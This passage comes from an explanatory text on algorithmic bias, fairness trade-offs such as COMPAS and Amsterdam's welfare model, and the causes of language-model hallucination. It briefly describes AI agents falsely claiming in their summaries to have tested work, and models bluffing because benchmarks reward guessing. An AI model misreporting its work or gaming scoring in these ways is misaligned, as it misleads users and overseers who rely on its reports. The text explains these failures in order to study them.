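With $k$ at one half, this gives 83%. The cooking example comes from *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017), which started research on bias amplification. Men were the cooks in 33% of the training pictures but only 16% of the model's predictions, which is close to the formula's result for a model that can tell a cook's gender half the time.

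Cooking was a strong case of amplification. The average across 212 activities was five percentage points, and fewer than half of the activities showed any. Zhao and colleagues then forced the model's overall predictions to stay close to the training proportions, which cut the average amplification by 40% with almost no loss of accuracy. But this type of correction aims only to restore the proportions in the data, so even a perfect one would leave women as two-thirds of the cooks.

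The argument implies that amplification should grow as the input becomes less useful for predicting the label. Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested this in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. They trained an image model to classify sets of 12 faces as more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the sets were more sad. When the training labels were accurate except for 3% switched from "happy" to "sad", making 53% of them "sad", the model classified 53% of sets as sad. When the labels were random but still 53% "sad", the model classified every set as sad.

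Stereotypes are therefore likely to have the most influence when an input contains little useful information, as with a blurred photograph or a thin résumé. Their influence also depends on how the system chooses its answer. A chatbot that picks words at random, in proportion to well-estimated probabilities, would reproduce the two-thirds majority instead of giving the majority answer every time.

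### How outputs change the data

Police records show where officers found crime, which depends partly on where they looked. Predictive policing software uses these records to determine where officers go next, which can create a feedback loop. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analysed this loop with an urn model.

Imagine an urn with a red ball for each crime recorded in neighbourhood A and a black ball for each crime recorded in neighbourhood B. Every morning, the police draw a ball at random, send their only officer to the matching neighbourhood and put the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, they add another ball of that colour. They add no balls for crimes in the other neighbourhood, because no officer was there to record them.

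If both neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, the police never learn this. The share of red balls settles at a random level, and the balls in the urn at the start determine how likely each level is. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final split is equally likely.

Now suppose that an officer has a 10% chance of finding a crime on a visit to A and an 11% chance on a visit to B. When the urn holds $n_A$ red and $n_B$ black balls, the next new ball is black with probability

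$$\frac{0.11\,n_B}{0.10\,n_A+0.11\,n_B}$$

With equal numbers of balls, this is 52%, which is also B's fair share of patrols. But once most of the balls are black, the officer visits B more often and finds more crimes there, so the next new ball is even more likely to be black. Ensign and colleagues proved that B's share eventually approaches 100%.

"Eventually" can be a very long time when the rates are so close. At average growth rates, an urn that started with one ball of each colour would still hold only about four black balls for every red one after A had recorded a million crimes. The imbalance grows faster when the rates differ more. In a simulation based on estimated drug use in two parts of Oakland, California, the busier area was receiving every patrol within 1,000 simulated days, although its fair share was 56.7%.

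Crime reports from residents weaken the loop, because they come from both areas wherever the officer is. If reports and police discoveries count equally, the paper's formula sends about 60% of patrols to the busier part of Oakland, an error of only three percentage points. However, this assumes that reports from both areas reflect the true crime rates. Ensign and colleagues also simulated PredPol, a commercial system, and found that it remained prone to the loop even with many reports.

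Their remedy is to discard discoveries more often in places that police visit more often. If A gets 90% of the patrols, the police discard 90% of their discoveries there and 10% of those in B. A then contributes $0.9 \times 0.1$ times its crime rate and B contributes $0.1 \times 0.9$ times its own, so the difference in patrols cancels out. The correction works only if officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go, so it might not help if they stop people more readily in one neighbourhood than in the other.

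### How people learn a model's bias

A biased output can also change people's judgement. Glickman and Sharot showed 50 people sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second. These people judged 53% of the sets to be more sad than happy, when the true figure was 50%. A model trained on their 5,000 answers raised the figure to 65%.

A new group of 50 people then judged 300 sets. For each set, they gave an answer, saw the model's and could then change their own. When they disagreed with the model, they switched about a third of the time. More importantly, they learned the model's bias and applied it to new faces even before seeing its answer. The share of "sad" first answers rose from a nearly balanced 51% in the first block of trials to 61% in the last.

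Nothing similar happened when participants saw other people's answers. This was partly because those answers were less biased, at about 55% "sad", but where participants thought the answers came from also mattered. When the researchers told participants that the model's answers came from a person, the share of participants' own answers that were "sad" rose only to 55%.

A further experiment used Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. When asked for pictures of financial managers, it produced White men 85% of the time, although men of all races make up only 44% of US financial managers. One group of participants picked which of six faces was most likely to be a financial manager, before and after seeing the generated pictures. They picked White men 32% of the time before and 38% after. A second group, which saw abstract patterns instead, showed no such rise.

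The experiments measured people soon after exposure, so they don't show how long the effect lasts. In the face experiment, nobody trained a second model on the shifted answers, which would have completed the feedback loop. The influence can also be useful, since people who worked with an accurate algorithm in another task became more accurate themselves.

Ordinary image searches may have a similar effect. In a study of 459 Americans, Guilbeault and colleagues asked some participants to find pictures of occupations on Google and then estimate the average age of people in each occupation. For the same occupation, those who picked a picture of a woman gave estimates 5.5 years lower than those who picked a picture of a man. Participants chose the pictures themselves, so part of this gap probably reflects what they already believed. But the gap was larger than in a comparison group that had seen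 no pictures of occupations and only said which gender was more common in each.

### Stereotypes in language models

Developers train chatbots to avoid openly prejudiced statements, so researchers now look for stereotypes indirectly. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues gave 12 models short texts in African American English or standard American English, for example with "I be so happy" in one version and "I am so happy" in the other. The prompts never mentioned race. The researchers measured which traits, jobs or court verdicts each model considered likely for the writer.

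The models linked the dialect with words such as "lazy" and "stupid", and with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where the text was the only evidence, they convicted 68.7% of the dialect speakers and 62.1% of the others. In murder cases, they sentenced 27.7% of the dialect speakers and 22.8% of the others to death. Real courts don't decide cases on a single tweet, so these figures show prejudice but don't predict actual verdicts. Tests with Appalachian English and with random errors did not explain the result, so it was not just a general bias against non-standard writing.

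When asked directly about African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave only positive traits. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 with its predecessor GPT-3, which developers had trained without human feedback (people's ratings of its answers). GPT-3.5's open stereotypes were much more favourable, but its hidden ones showed no significant improvement. A likely reason is that raters recognise an open insult, while few examples teach a model to treat two dialects equally.

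These models are now old, but later tests still find differences between dialects. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that all six models it tested were more likely to continue a dialect text in standard English than in dialect. The models also disagreed with themselves on whether a text was positive or negative in 15% to 53% of pairs when the same text was given in dialect and in standard English, which is a more serious problem for anyone who uses them to sort messages. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found more bias when a model compared two texts than when it rated each alone. A system that ranks applicants against each other could therefore be more biased than a test of single applications suggests.

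*Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), by Bai and colleagues, uses another indirect method. A model receives a mixed list of career and family words and must put a man's or a woman's name, such as Ben or Julia, beside each one. The score is the share of career words given to men, plus the share of family words given to women, minus 1. It runs from −1 to 1, and an even split gives 0. Bai and colleagues tested for 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health in models that showed little bias when asked openly, and found significant bias for 15. According to *Cross-Language Bias Examination in Large Language Models* (2025), the scores help predict a model's decisions.

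Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, repeated the test for those 15 stereotypes on models from 2024 and 2025, with and without a stage of written reasoning before the answer:

| Models | Average score without reasoning | Average score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 (OpenAI) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 0.59 | 0.18 |
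| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 (Meta) | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Claude's scores imply that the share of stereotyped pairings fell from 79% to 59%, if both halves of the list are equally biased. The OpenAI row compares two different models, so reasoning may not account for the whole difference. Reasoning did not reduce associations for neutral words that tend to appear in good or bad contexts, such as "cause", which often comes before "damage". This suggests that reasoning helps some models recognise and avoid social stereotypes, rather than weakening learned associations in general.

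Larger models aren't necessarily less biased. *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) found that explicit bias fell as models grew, while implicit bias tended to rise. In *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, ChatGPT-4o scored 0.45 and a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, scored 0.22. But a low score doesn't always mean a model is fair, because a model that answers at random because it can't follow the task would also score about zero.

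The association between women and youth also appears in text that models write. Guilbeault and colleagues had ChatGPT, running GPT-4o mini, write 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations, using men's and women's names matched for popularity and perceived age. On average, the women in the résumés were 1.6 years younger than the men and had almost a year less relevant experience. When the same model scored the résumés, older applicants got higher scores, and age raised men's scores more than women's. Older men scored highest, but young women scored above young men.

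### Which job applicants do models favour?

Several recent audits found that models used in hiring favor women and minorities, although these associations might suggest the reverse. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, asked 14 models whether to call applicants for a first interview, using 24,024 pairs of applications that differed only in whether the name sounded Black or White.

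GPT-3.5, from 2023, favoured White names by 2.1 percentage points, close to the gap that field experiments have found among human employers. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3 points, and four showed no clear difference. Most of the later models also favoured women, Claude 3 Haiku by as much as 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no clear gap for race or gender.

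Gao and colleagues suspect that developers' later training first overcorrected the old bias and then brought the models closer to neutral. That is plausible, but they did not test the same model before and after such training, and they included only one model from the older generation.

Asking a different question can also reverse the result. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made male and female versions of 2,484 résumés and asked five models, most of them older, to estimate a salary. Every model gave the male versions higher estimates on average, by 1% to 2.8%. Besides the name, title and pronouns, the versions differed in their descriptions, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. Where the name, title and pronouns alone had a detectable effect, they explained roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap.

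Three of these studies included GPT-4o mini. The model slightly favoured Black names for interviews, scored young women above young men, and estimated lower salaries for women, so a single label such as "biased against women" does not describe all of its results.

The wording and context of the request matter too. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Karvonen and Marks in which adding realistic hiring details produced gaps of up to 12 points in favour of Black and female applicants, even with instructions to avoid bias. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) found that, on average, Gemini 2.0 Flash discriminated little or not at all against women or people with Arabic-sounding names, but a weak reputation or having only some of the required skills hurt minority applicants more than others.

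### Do models simply copy society?

Algorithms partly reflect society, since they learn associations from what people write and photograph, but that material is already selective. In US sales jobs, women were older than men in every census year that Guilbeault and colleagues examined, yet Google's pictures showed the men as older. The hidden stereotypes that Hofmann and colleagues found were closest to attitudes Americans expressed in 1933 and hardly matched those from 2012.

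Models sometimes reverse a real-world pattern, which amplification can't explain either. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) tested four models that take both pictures and text, using pictures of people whose gender was unclear. About 92% of American hairdressers are women, so a model that copied or exaggerated employment statistics would usually answer "woman". All four models instead classified the hairdressers as men 88% to 97% of the time. When asked only to describe the picture, most of the models avoided mentioning gender.

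Copying human bias would also not explain why later models prefer Black and female applicants in tests where human employers have tended to prefer White ones. That preference is still a functional failure, because the applicants in each pair have the same qualifications. An employer can't tell how a model will rank its own applicants from the model's polite answers about a group or from a published audit. It has to test the model with its own prompt, on the same kind of decision.

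## Can a biased system be made fair to every group?

Developers can often make a system fairer by one measure, but several reasonable measures of fairness conflict, so a system that satisfies one may have to fail another. This conflict became widely known in 2016 through a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime.

### Three ways to count errors

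COMPAS gives each defendant a risk score from 1 to 10. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, by the non-profit newsroom ProPublica, describes the method behind the dispute. ProPublica's reporters obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, and checked which defendants were arrested again within two years. They counted any score of 5 or more as "higher risk".

| Rating and outcome | Black defendants | White defendants |
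|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher risk, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Low risk, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Low risk, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |

The false positive rate is the share of people with no new arrest whom the tool had rated higher risk. It was 805 out of 1,795 (45%) for Black defendants and 349 out of 1,488 (23%) for White defendants. The false negative rate is the share of people with a new arrest whom the tool had rated low risk. It was 28% for Black defendants and 48% for White defendants. A fairness rule called error rate balance requires both rates to be the same for every group.

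Predictive parity requires the positive predictive value, the share of people rated higher risk who were arrested again, to be equal across groups. That share was 63% for Black defendants and 59% for White defendants. Calibration is a similar rule for scores, under which people with the same score should have the same chance of a new arrest, whatever their group. Statistical parity ignores outcomes and requires the tool to rate the same share of each group as higher risk. In Broward County, the tool rated 59% of Black defendants and 35% of White defendants as higher risk.

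### Why both sides could be right about COMPAS

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased because, among defendants who were not arrested again, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to have a higher-risk rating. Northpointe, which made COMPAS and later became equivant, rejected this conclusion in its *Response to ProPublica*, arguing that a higher-risk rating meant about the same for both groups, since roughly six in ten people with that rating in each group were arrested again. ProPublica replied that this might satisfy the judges who use the tool, but that a defendant wrongly labeled a future criminal would see it very differently.

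A reanalysis, *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), found a mistake in how ProPublica built its dataset. Correcting it lowers the overall rate of new arrests from 45.1% to 36.2% and changes the predictive values. The correction hardly affects the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why the two sides' figures are compatible. Let $p$ be a group's base rate, the share of its members who have the outcome. In a group of $N$ people, the tool correctly flags $pN(1-\text{FNR})$, where FNR is the false negative rate. For every correct flag there are $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$ wrong ones, where PPV is the positive predictive value. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the $(1-p)N$ people without the outcome gives the false positive rate:

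$$\text{FPR}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\times(1-\text{FNR})$$

Suppose a tool predicts who will reoffend in two groups of 1,000 people. In both groups, 70% of the people it flags reoffend, and it misses 30% of those who reoffend. If half of the first group reoffends, the tool wrongly flags 150 of the 500 people who do not, a false positive rate of 30%. If 30% of the second group reoffends, it wrongly flags 90 of 700, or about 13%. The developers could raise the second group's false positive rate to 30%, but the tool would then flag 210 people rightly and 210 wrongly, so only 50% of the people flagged in that group would reoffend, compared with 70% in the first.

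In Broward County, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants were recorded as reoffending. Chouldechova calculated that, to give both groups the White false positive rate and equal predictive values, the tool would have to miss about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffended, compared with the 28% it actually missed. Alternatively, the courts could use a higher cutoff for Black defendants and let the predictive values differ. If both groups had the White error rates, the predictive value would be about 70% for Black defendants and 59% for White defendants.

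The exceptions are equal base rates and perfect prediction. For yes-or-no ratings, prediction need not be perfect as long as the tool never makes a false positive. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores. It considers three conditions: calibration, equal average scores across groups among people who have the outcome, and equal average scores across groups among those who do not. Scores can meet all three only in the same two cases, whether an algorithm or a person assigns them. Statistical parity also conflicts with calibration and with equal error rates when base rates differ, according to *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026).

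How much this matters depends on how far apart the base rates are. If the base rates in the example above were 50% and 45%, the false positive rates would be 30% and 25%, a gap that many people might accept. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites a study of 18 real datasets in which many models came close to meeting the conflicting rules when small gaps were allowed. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a model can come close to meeting all their conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or its predictions are nearly perfect, so compromise is harder when base rates differ widely.

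### Which part of a gap is a defect?

Developers can fix the part of a gap between groups that comes from bad labels or too little data on one group. Better prediction also narrows the part that comes from different base rates. If the tool in the example improved to a predictive value of 0.9 and a false negative rate of 0.1, the false positive rate would fall from 30% to 10% for one group and from 13% to 4% for the other, shrinking the gap from 17 percentage points to 6.

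A tool with too little data on one group may rank people in that group less accurately than others. COMPAS was about equally accurate for Black and White defendants, though mediocre for both. On a measure similar to the AUC used for the sepsis model, ProPublica calculated scores of 0.625 for White defendants and 0.623 for Black defendants. Similar accuracy doesn't rule out a defect. Chouldechova found that among defendants with no new arrest, the odds of a higher-risk rating were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for White defendants, and still 1.7 times as high after adjusting for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge.

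The recorded base rates may be biased, because an arrest is only a proxy for a crime. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Uneven policing, like uneven diagnosis, can make two similar groups look different in the records. If half of each group reoffends, but police catch all the reoffenders in one group and 60% in the other, the recorded base rates are 50% and 30%, as in the example. A tool with equal predictive values on those records would have unequal recorded false positive rates. No fairness rule can correct the bias in the records, since all the rules except statistical parity rely on the recorded outcomes.

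Once developers have fixed what they can, someone must choose between the fairness rules, and the best choice depends on how mistakes affect people. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests equal false negative rates for a screening test that leads only to a second look. For detention, it suggests equal false positive rates, because a false positive means locking up someone who would not have offended. For a medical score that a doctor reads against a single threshold, it recommends calibration.

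Chouldechova's analysis also shows how to estimate the effect of unequal false positive rates on sentences. Suppose a higher-risk rating added 12 months to a sentence. Among people who would not reoffend, the average difference in sentence between two groups would be 12 months times the difference in their false positive rates. With the Broward County figures, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve about two and a half months longer on average than white defendants who would not reoffend.

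### Correcting the data, the training or the threshold

Developers can try to correct a bias at three points, each with a drawback. They can change the training data, for example by giving some records more weight. This works with any type of model, but *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that such methods often lack strong guarantees about how much accuracy will be lost. Developers can also add a penalty for unfairness during training. This typically gives the best balance between fairness and accuracy, but a customer who bought a finished system usually can't do it. Finally, they can adjust the finished model's outputs, often by setting a different threshold for each group. This requires no retraining, but the operator must know each person's group and treat people with the same score differently.

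In *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared methods of all three types. In one test, they trained four conventional models on the Broward County records and averaged the results. The error gap below is the average of the racial gaps in false positive and false negative rates.

| Correction | Where it acts | Error gap (percentage points) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
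| None | – | 25.7 | 64.6% |
| Weaken the link between race and outcome in the records | Data | 5.4 | 64.3% |
| Penalise the model when a second model can guess race from its predictions | Training | 13.4 | 65.3% |
| Change some predictions to equalise error rates | Output | 3.0 | 60.5% |

The output method nearly closed the gap but made about 41 more wrong predictions per 1,000 people. The data method did almost as well and added almost no wrong predictions. But these results don't hold for every task. When Li and colleagues used the training method to reduce bias between men and women on the same records, the error gap grew from 25.9 to 32.9 points. On income data, the method cut the difference between the shares of men and women predicted to earn a high income from 18 points to 5. A developer who measured only that difference would have counted this as a success, but the error gap rose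 from 8.6 to 11.7 points.

Replacing the conventional model with a chatbot's language model made the predictions less fair. Without correction, GPT-4o mini predicted new arrests with 64.3% accuracy, about the same as the conventional models, but its racial error gap was 62 points. Eight methods that put selected examples in the prompt reduced the gap to 40 points on average. On the income data, GPT-5 and three other stronger models also did worse overall than corrected conventional models. Li and colleagues found that earlier, more favourable studies had used test sets with equal numbers from each group and outcome, which made the gaps look smaller than they would be in real use.

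A correction can also make a nearly fair system less fair. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, tested group-specific thresholds in eight evaluations, including lending, health care and education. The thresholds reduced disparity in 9 of the 14 cases where groups' selection rates had differed by more than 20 points, but increased it in 3 of the 4 where the difference had been under 5 points. Four cases are too few to establish a general rule. In the other five large-disparity cases, the thresholds also reduced disparity when Narla either excluded very small groups or set the thresholds on data the model had not been trained on. Some apparent failures of a correction may therefore result from how it was measured.

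### Can equality make people worse off?

A rule that only compares groups doesn't specify which group's results should change. Suppose a cancer test finds 90 of every 100 cancers in one group and 70 of every 100 in another. Developers could satisfy the rule by making the test miss 20 more of every 100 cancers in the first group, without finding any more in the second. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this levelling down. They argue that many fairness methods level down, and that developers can rarely justify doing so, least of all in medicine, where an accurate result is valuable in itself.

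One reply is that when one group loses, another often gains. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested eight bias-reduction methods on tabular data (records in rows and columns, such as loan applications). Across 256 combinations of method and task, the share of favourable decisions rose for the disadvantaged group in 64% and fell for the advantaged group in 52%. Earlier studies of image and text models had found levelling down, so the objection may be stronger for those models. When an employer has a fixed number of jobs, giving more to one group means giving fewer to another.

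However, a favourable decision does not always help the person who gets it. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the method that equalises error rates gave favourable decisions to a larger share of the disadvantaged group. The share rose from 60.5% to 63.1% among qualified people and from 22.9% to 28.7% among unqualified people. In lending, some of those unqualified people would get loans they could not repay.

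Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a minimum standard for every group instead of requiring equality. In the cancer example, a minimum of 85% would leave the first group's results unchanged and force developers to improve the second group's. They could collect better data or lower the second group's threshold, though a lower threshold would send more healthy people for further tests. Chen and colleagues similarly applied a correction only to the disadvantaged group. That group did better without the other doing worse, and the overall share of favourable decisions was about one percentage point higher than when they corrected both groups. A bank might be able to approve that one extra applicant in every hundred, but an employer with a fixed number of jobs could not make the extra hire.

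### A correction that failed in use

Amsterdam tried to build a fair algorithm, Smart Check, to decide which welfare applications to investigate. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, analysed the model with the city's cooperation and found a pattern like the one in Florida. Among applicants who had done nothing to warrant an investigation, the first version flagged 44% of non-Dutch people and 26% of Dutch people. But it was wrong about 40% of the Dutch people it flagged, compared with 33% of the non-Dutch people.

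The city decided that the model should wrongly flag the same share of applicants in each group. It then reweighted past cases in the training data, for example by giving less weight to applicants of non-Western nationality whose applications had warranted investigation. In tests, this almost removed the difference in that share between Western and non-Western applicants. But the difference in the share of flags that were wrong grew, as the identity implies. The model also became less fair to full-time parents, a group the city had not checked.

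In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model, and the bias reversed. The model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and women than men. It also flagged more people than intended and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that warranted investigation. More than half of the training cases had warranted investigation, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients, so the threshold for flagging was probably too low. That would explain the extra flags but not the reversed bias, whose cause remains unclear.

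The city ended the pilot that November, after spending about €500,000, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). It went back to using caseworkers. The city's own analysis found that they were also more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

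## Why do language models state falsehoods as fact?

A language model can state a falsehood as fluently as a truth because it learns how text usually continues, not whether the text is true. A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. They also asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each model gave a different title, and none gave the correct title or year.

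In training text, a date usually follows the words "was born on". Models learn this form easily because it is the same for everyone. The date follows no pattern, so a model can learn it only from text that mentions it. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, because so many documents mention it. Where such text is missing, training still rewards the model for predicting some date, and the best prediction spreads the probability over all 365 days of the year. The chatbot then picks one of them and states it without any sign that it is a guess.

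### Inventions, misread sources and false reports

Invented facts include wrong birthdays, the non-existent cases that lawyers have cited in court filings, and the made-up references in a Deloitte report for the Australian government. To detect them, a reader has to check sources outside the conversation.

A model can also contradict material it is given. When Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, although the word was in the question. An error about a cited source is harder to notice, because a reader who checks only that the source exists will miss it. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that cited a real paper on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The model wrote that the questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge", but the paper requires answers that do not change over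 time. Air Canada's chatbot made a similar error when it misstated a refund rule on the airline's own website.

Agents can give false reports of their own work. An agent is a system that uses a language model to carry out a task in many steps, such as editing files and running programs, and then writes a summary for the user. If the agent writes that it tested a program when it did not, the user cannot find the error by checking a reference book and needs a record of what the agent did.

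Researchers define hallucination differently. Kalai and colleagues count any plausible falsehood. Fan and colleagues count only statements that lack support in the model's training or in the documents it has received, and they exclude outdated information and faulty reasoning. A chatbot that gives an old voting rule is therefore hallucinating under the first definition but not the second. Such differences are one reason hallucination rates from different tests are not comparable.

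### Why true training text still produces false statements

Developers train a chatbot in two stages. Pretraining produces a base model by fitting it to a very large body of text. Post-training turns the base model into a useful assistant, partly by rewarding answers that people or other programs rate highly. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, give a separate explanation of hallucination for each stage.

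For pretraining, they compare producing a valid statement with judging whether a given statement is valid. A base model can serve as a judge because it assigns a probability to every statement. Let $V$ be the set of valid statements and $E$ the set of plausible but false ones. The judge accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$ and rejects it otherwise. Half of the judge's test consists of valid statements, drawn as they occur in the training text, and half consists of false statements picked at random. If the judge is wrong about a share $\text{err}_{\text{judge}}$ of this test, the share of false statements among those the model produces is at least

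$$\text{err}\;\ge\;2\,\text{err}_{\text{judge}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

The last term, $\delta$, measures how poorly the model is calibrated. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and the share of the training text those statements make up.

The bound holds because each of the judge's mistakes means that the model places some probability on false statements. If the judge accepts 5% of the false statements, the model gives each of those a probability above $1/|E|$, so together they make up more than 5% of its output. If the judge rejects 20% of the valid text, a model with $\delta=0$ places 20% of its probability on statements below the threshold. At most $|V|/|E|$ of that can fall on valid statements, and the rest falls on false ones. The two percentages add up to twice the judge's error rate because each refers to only half of the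 test.

For separate questions, $|V|/|E|$ becomes the largest number of valid answers to any question divided by the smallest number of wrong ones. In the birthday example, both this ratio and the threshold are 1/364. Suppose a model has learned the right date for 80% of the questions and gives every date a probability of 1/365 for the other 20%. Since 1/365 is just below the threshold, the judge rejects the right date for those 20%. The judge correctly rejects every wrong date, so its overall error rate is 10%. With $\delta=0$, the bound is $20\%-0.3\%$, or 19.7%. The model's actual error rate is 20% of 364/365, or 19.9%.

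The model could avoid all these errors by answering "I don't know" to the 20%. But people who write down birthdays usually know them, so "I don't know" would be a poor prediction of the training text. In the example, $\delta$ would rise to 20% and the bound would fall below zero. A well-trained base model should have a small $\delta$, however, because whenever $\delta$ is not zero, scaling the probabilities of the accepted statements up or down reduces the average penalty in pretraining. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 fit this expectation. The base model's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched how often it was right, and the match was worse after post-training.

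The argument assumes that the training text contains no errors. Real text contains many, and a model may repeat them, so actual error rates may be higher. The argument applies to any system that developers fit to the distribution of text, whether or not it predicts one word at a time.

### How rare facts set a floor

The bound does not specify how many facts a model has no chance of learning. Kalai and colleagues estimate this from the facts that appear exactly once in the training data, using a method that goes back to the mathematician Alan Turing. If many people in a collection of birthday notices appear only once, many others are probably missing from it. The singleton rate, $\text{sr}$, is the number of questions that appear once with an answer, divided by the number of training examples, $N$. It estimates the chance that the next question will be about someone who is not in the data.

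The floor is easy to misread as a claim that models get facts wrong if they saw them only once. A model may well have memorised those. The errors in the proof come from facts that it never saw, and the singletons serve to estimate how common such facts are. With a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{err}\;\ge\;\text{sr}-\frac{2}{\min_c|E_c|}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta$$

where $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$. The 2 is there because both the right date and "I don't know" now count as valid answers.

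Suppose the data contain 100 million birthday statements, 20% of them about people who appear only once, and $\delta$ is 1%. The second term is 0.5% and the third is 1.5%, so the base model must be wrong at least 17% of the time. With only 10,000 statements, the third term alone would be 90% and the bound would be useless. With large amounts of data, the bound is close to the lowest error rate a calibrated model can achieve, since the paper also describes a method whose error rate exceeds the singleton rate by at most $13/\sqrt N$.

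This result holds only for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, and only if people ask about them as often as the training text mentions them. It also assumes each answer can be written in only one way. A capital city or a chemical formula may be easier to infer from other knowledge, so the singleton rate does not predict how often a chatbot will be wrong in general.

Language models can also make errors because they process text in chunks rather than single letters. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted letters even though counting follows a simple rule. The model receives "DEEPSEEK" as D, EEP, SEE and K. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and reliably found the one D. Models can also err on questions unlike most of their training data, such as whether a pound of feathers is heavier than a pound of lead.

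### Why guessing survives post-training

Post-training reduces some false statements, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. It could also teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to teach this, because the tests they compete on reward guessing. The researchers examined ten popular tests, nine of which mark each answer as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades on a scale, but it may still score an admission of ignorance below a fair answer with an invented detail.

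In a hypothetical test of 100 questions, each correct answer earns one point. Two models can reliably answer the same 70 questions and have a 20% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. The model that guesses scores 76 on average, while the one that answers "I don't know" scores 70. The model that guesses therefore ranks higher, despite making 24 false statements on average.

The proposed remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer earns $-t/(1-t)$, where $t$ is a confidence threshold between 0 and 1. A model that is right with probability $q$ can expect

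$$q-(1-q)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points from answering. This is above zero only if $q$ is greater than $t$. With $t=0.75$, a wrong answer costs $0.75/0.25=3$ points. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but its own formula gives 3.) A model that is 60% sure would lose 0.6 points on average by answering, while one that is 80% sure would gain 0.2. In the 100-question test, the guesser's expected score falls from 76 to $76-3\times24=4$, and the other model still gets 70.

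Several national exams have used similar penalties. Kalai and colleagues go further by proposing to state the threshold in the instructions and to change established tests, such as the programming test SWE-bench, rather than create more hallucination tests that developers can ignore. A doctor's assistant should be more cautious than a quiz partner, and a model that can follow any stated threshold can suit both uses.

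The mathematics shows how to get the best score, but not how much of the hallucination in today's chatbots results from such scoring. Measuring that would require training otherwise identical models under both scoring rules and comparing them. Developers also use private tests and users' ratings, which could discourage or encourage bluffing.

### Is hallucination inevitable?

Xu and colleagues argued in 2024 that no language model can be free of hallucinations. Their proof uses a technique from computability theory, the study of what computer programs can and cannot do. It lists all possible models as $h_1, h_2, \dots$ and all questions as $s_1, s_2, \dots$, then describes a world in which the correct answer to question $s_n$ is one that none of the first $n$ models gives. In that world, $h_1$ is wrong about every question, $h_2$ is wrong from the second question onwards, and so on, so every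 model is wrong about infinitely many questions. More data or a better design would not prevent this, because the improved model is already on the list.

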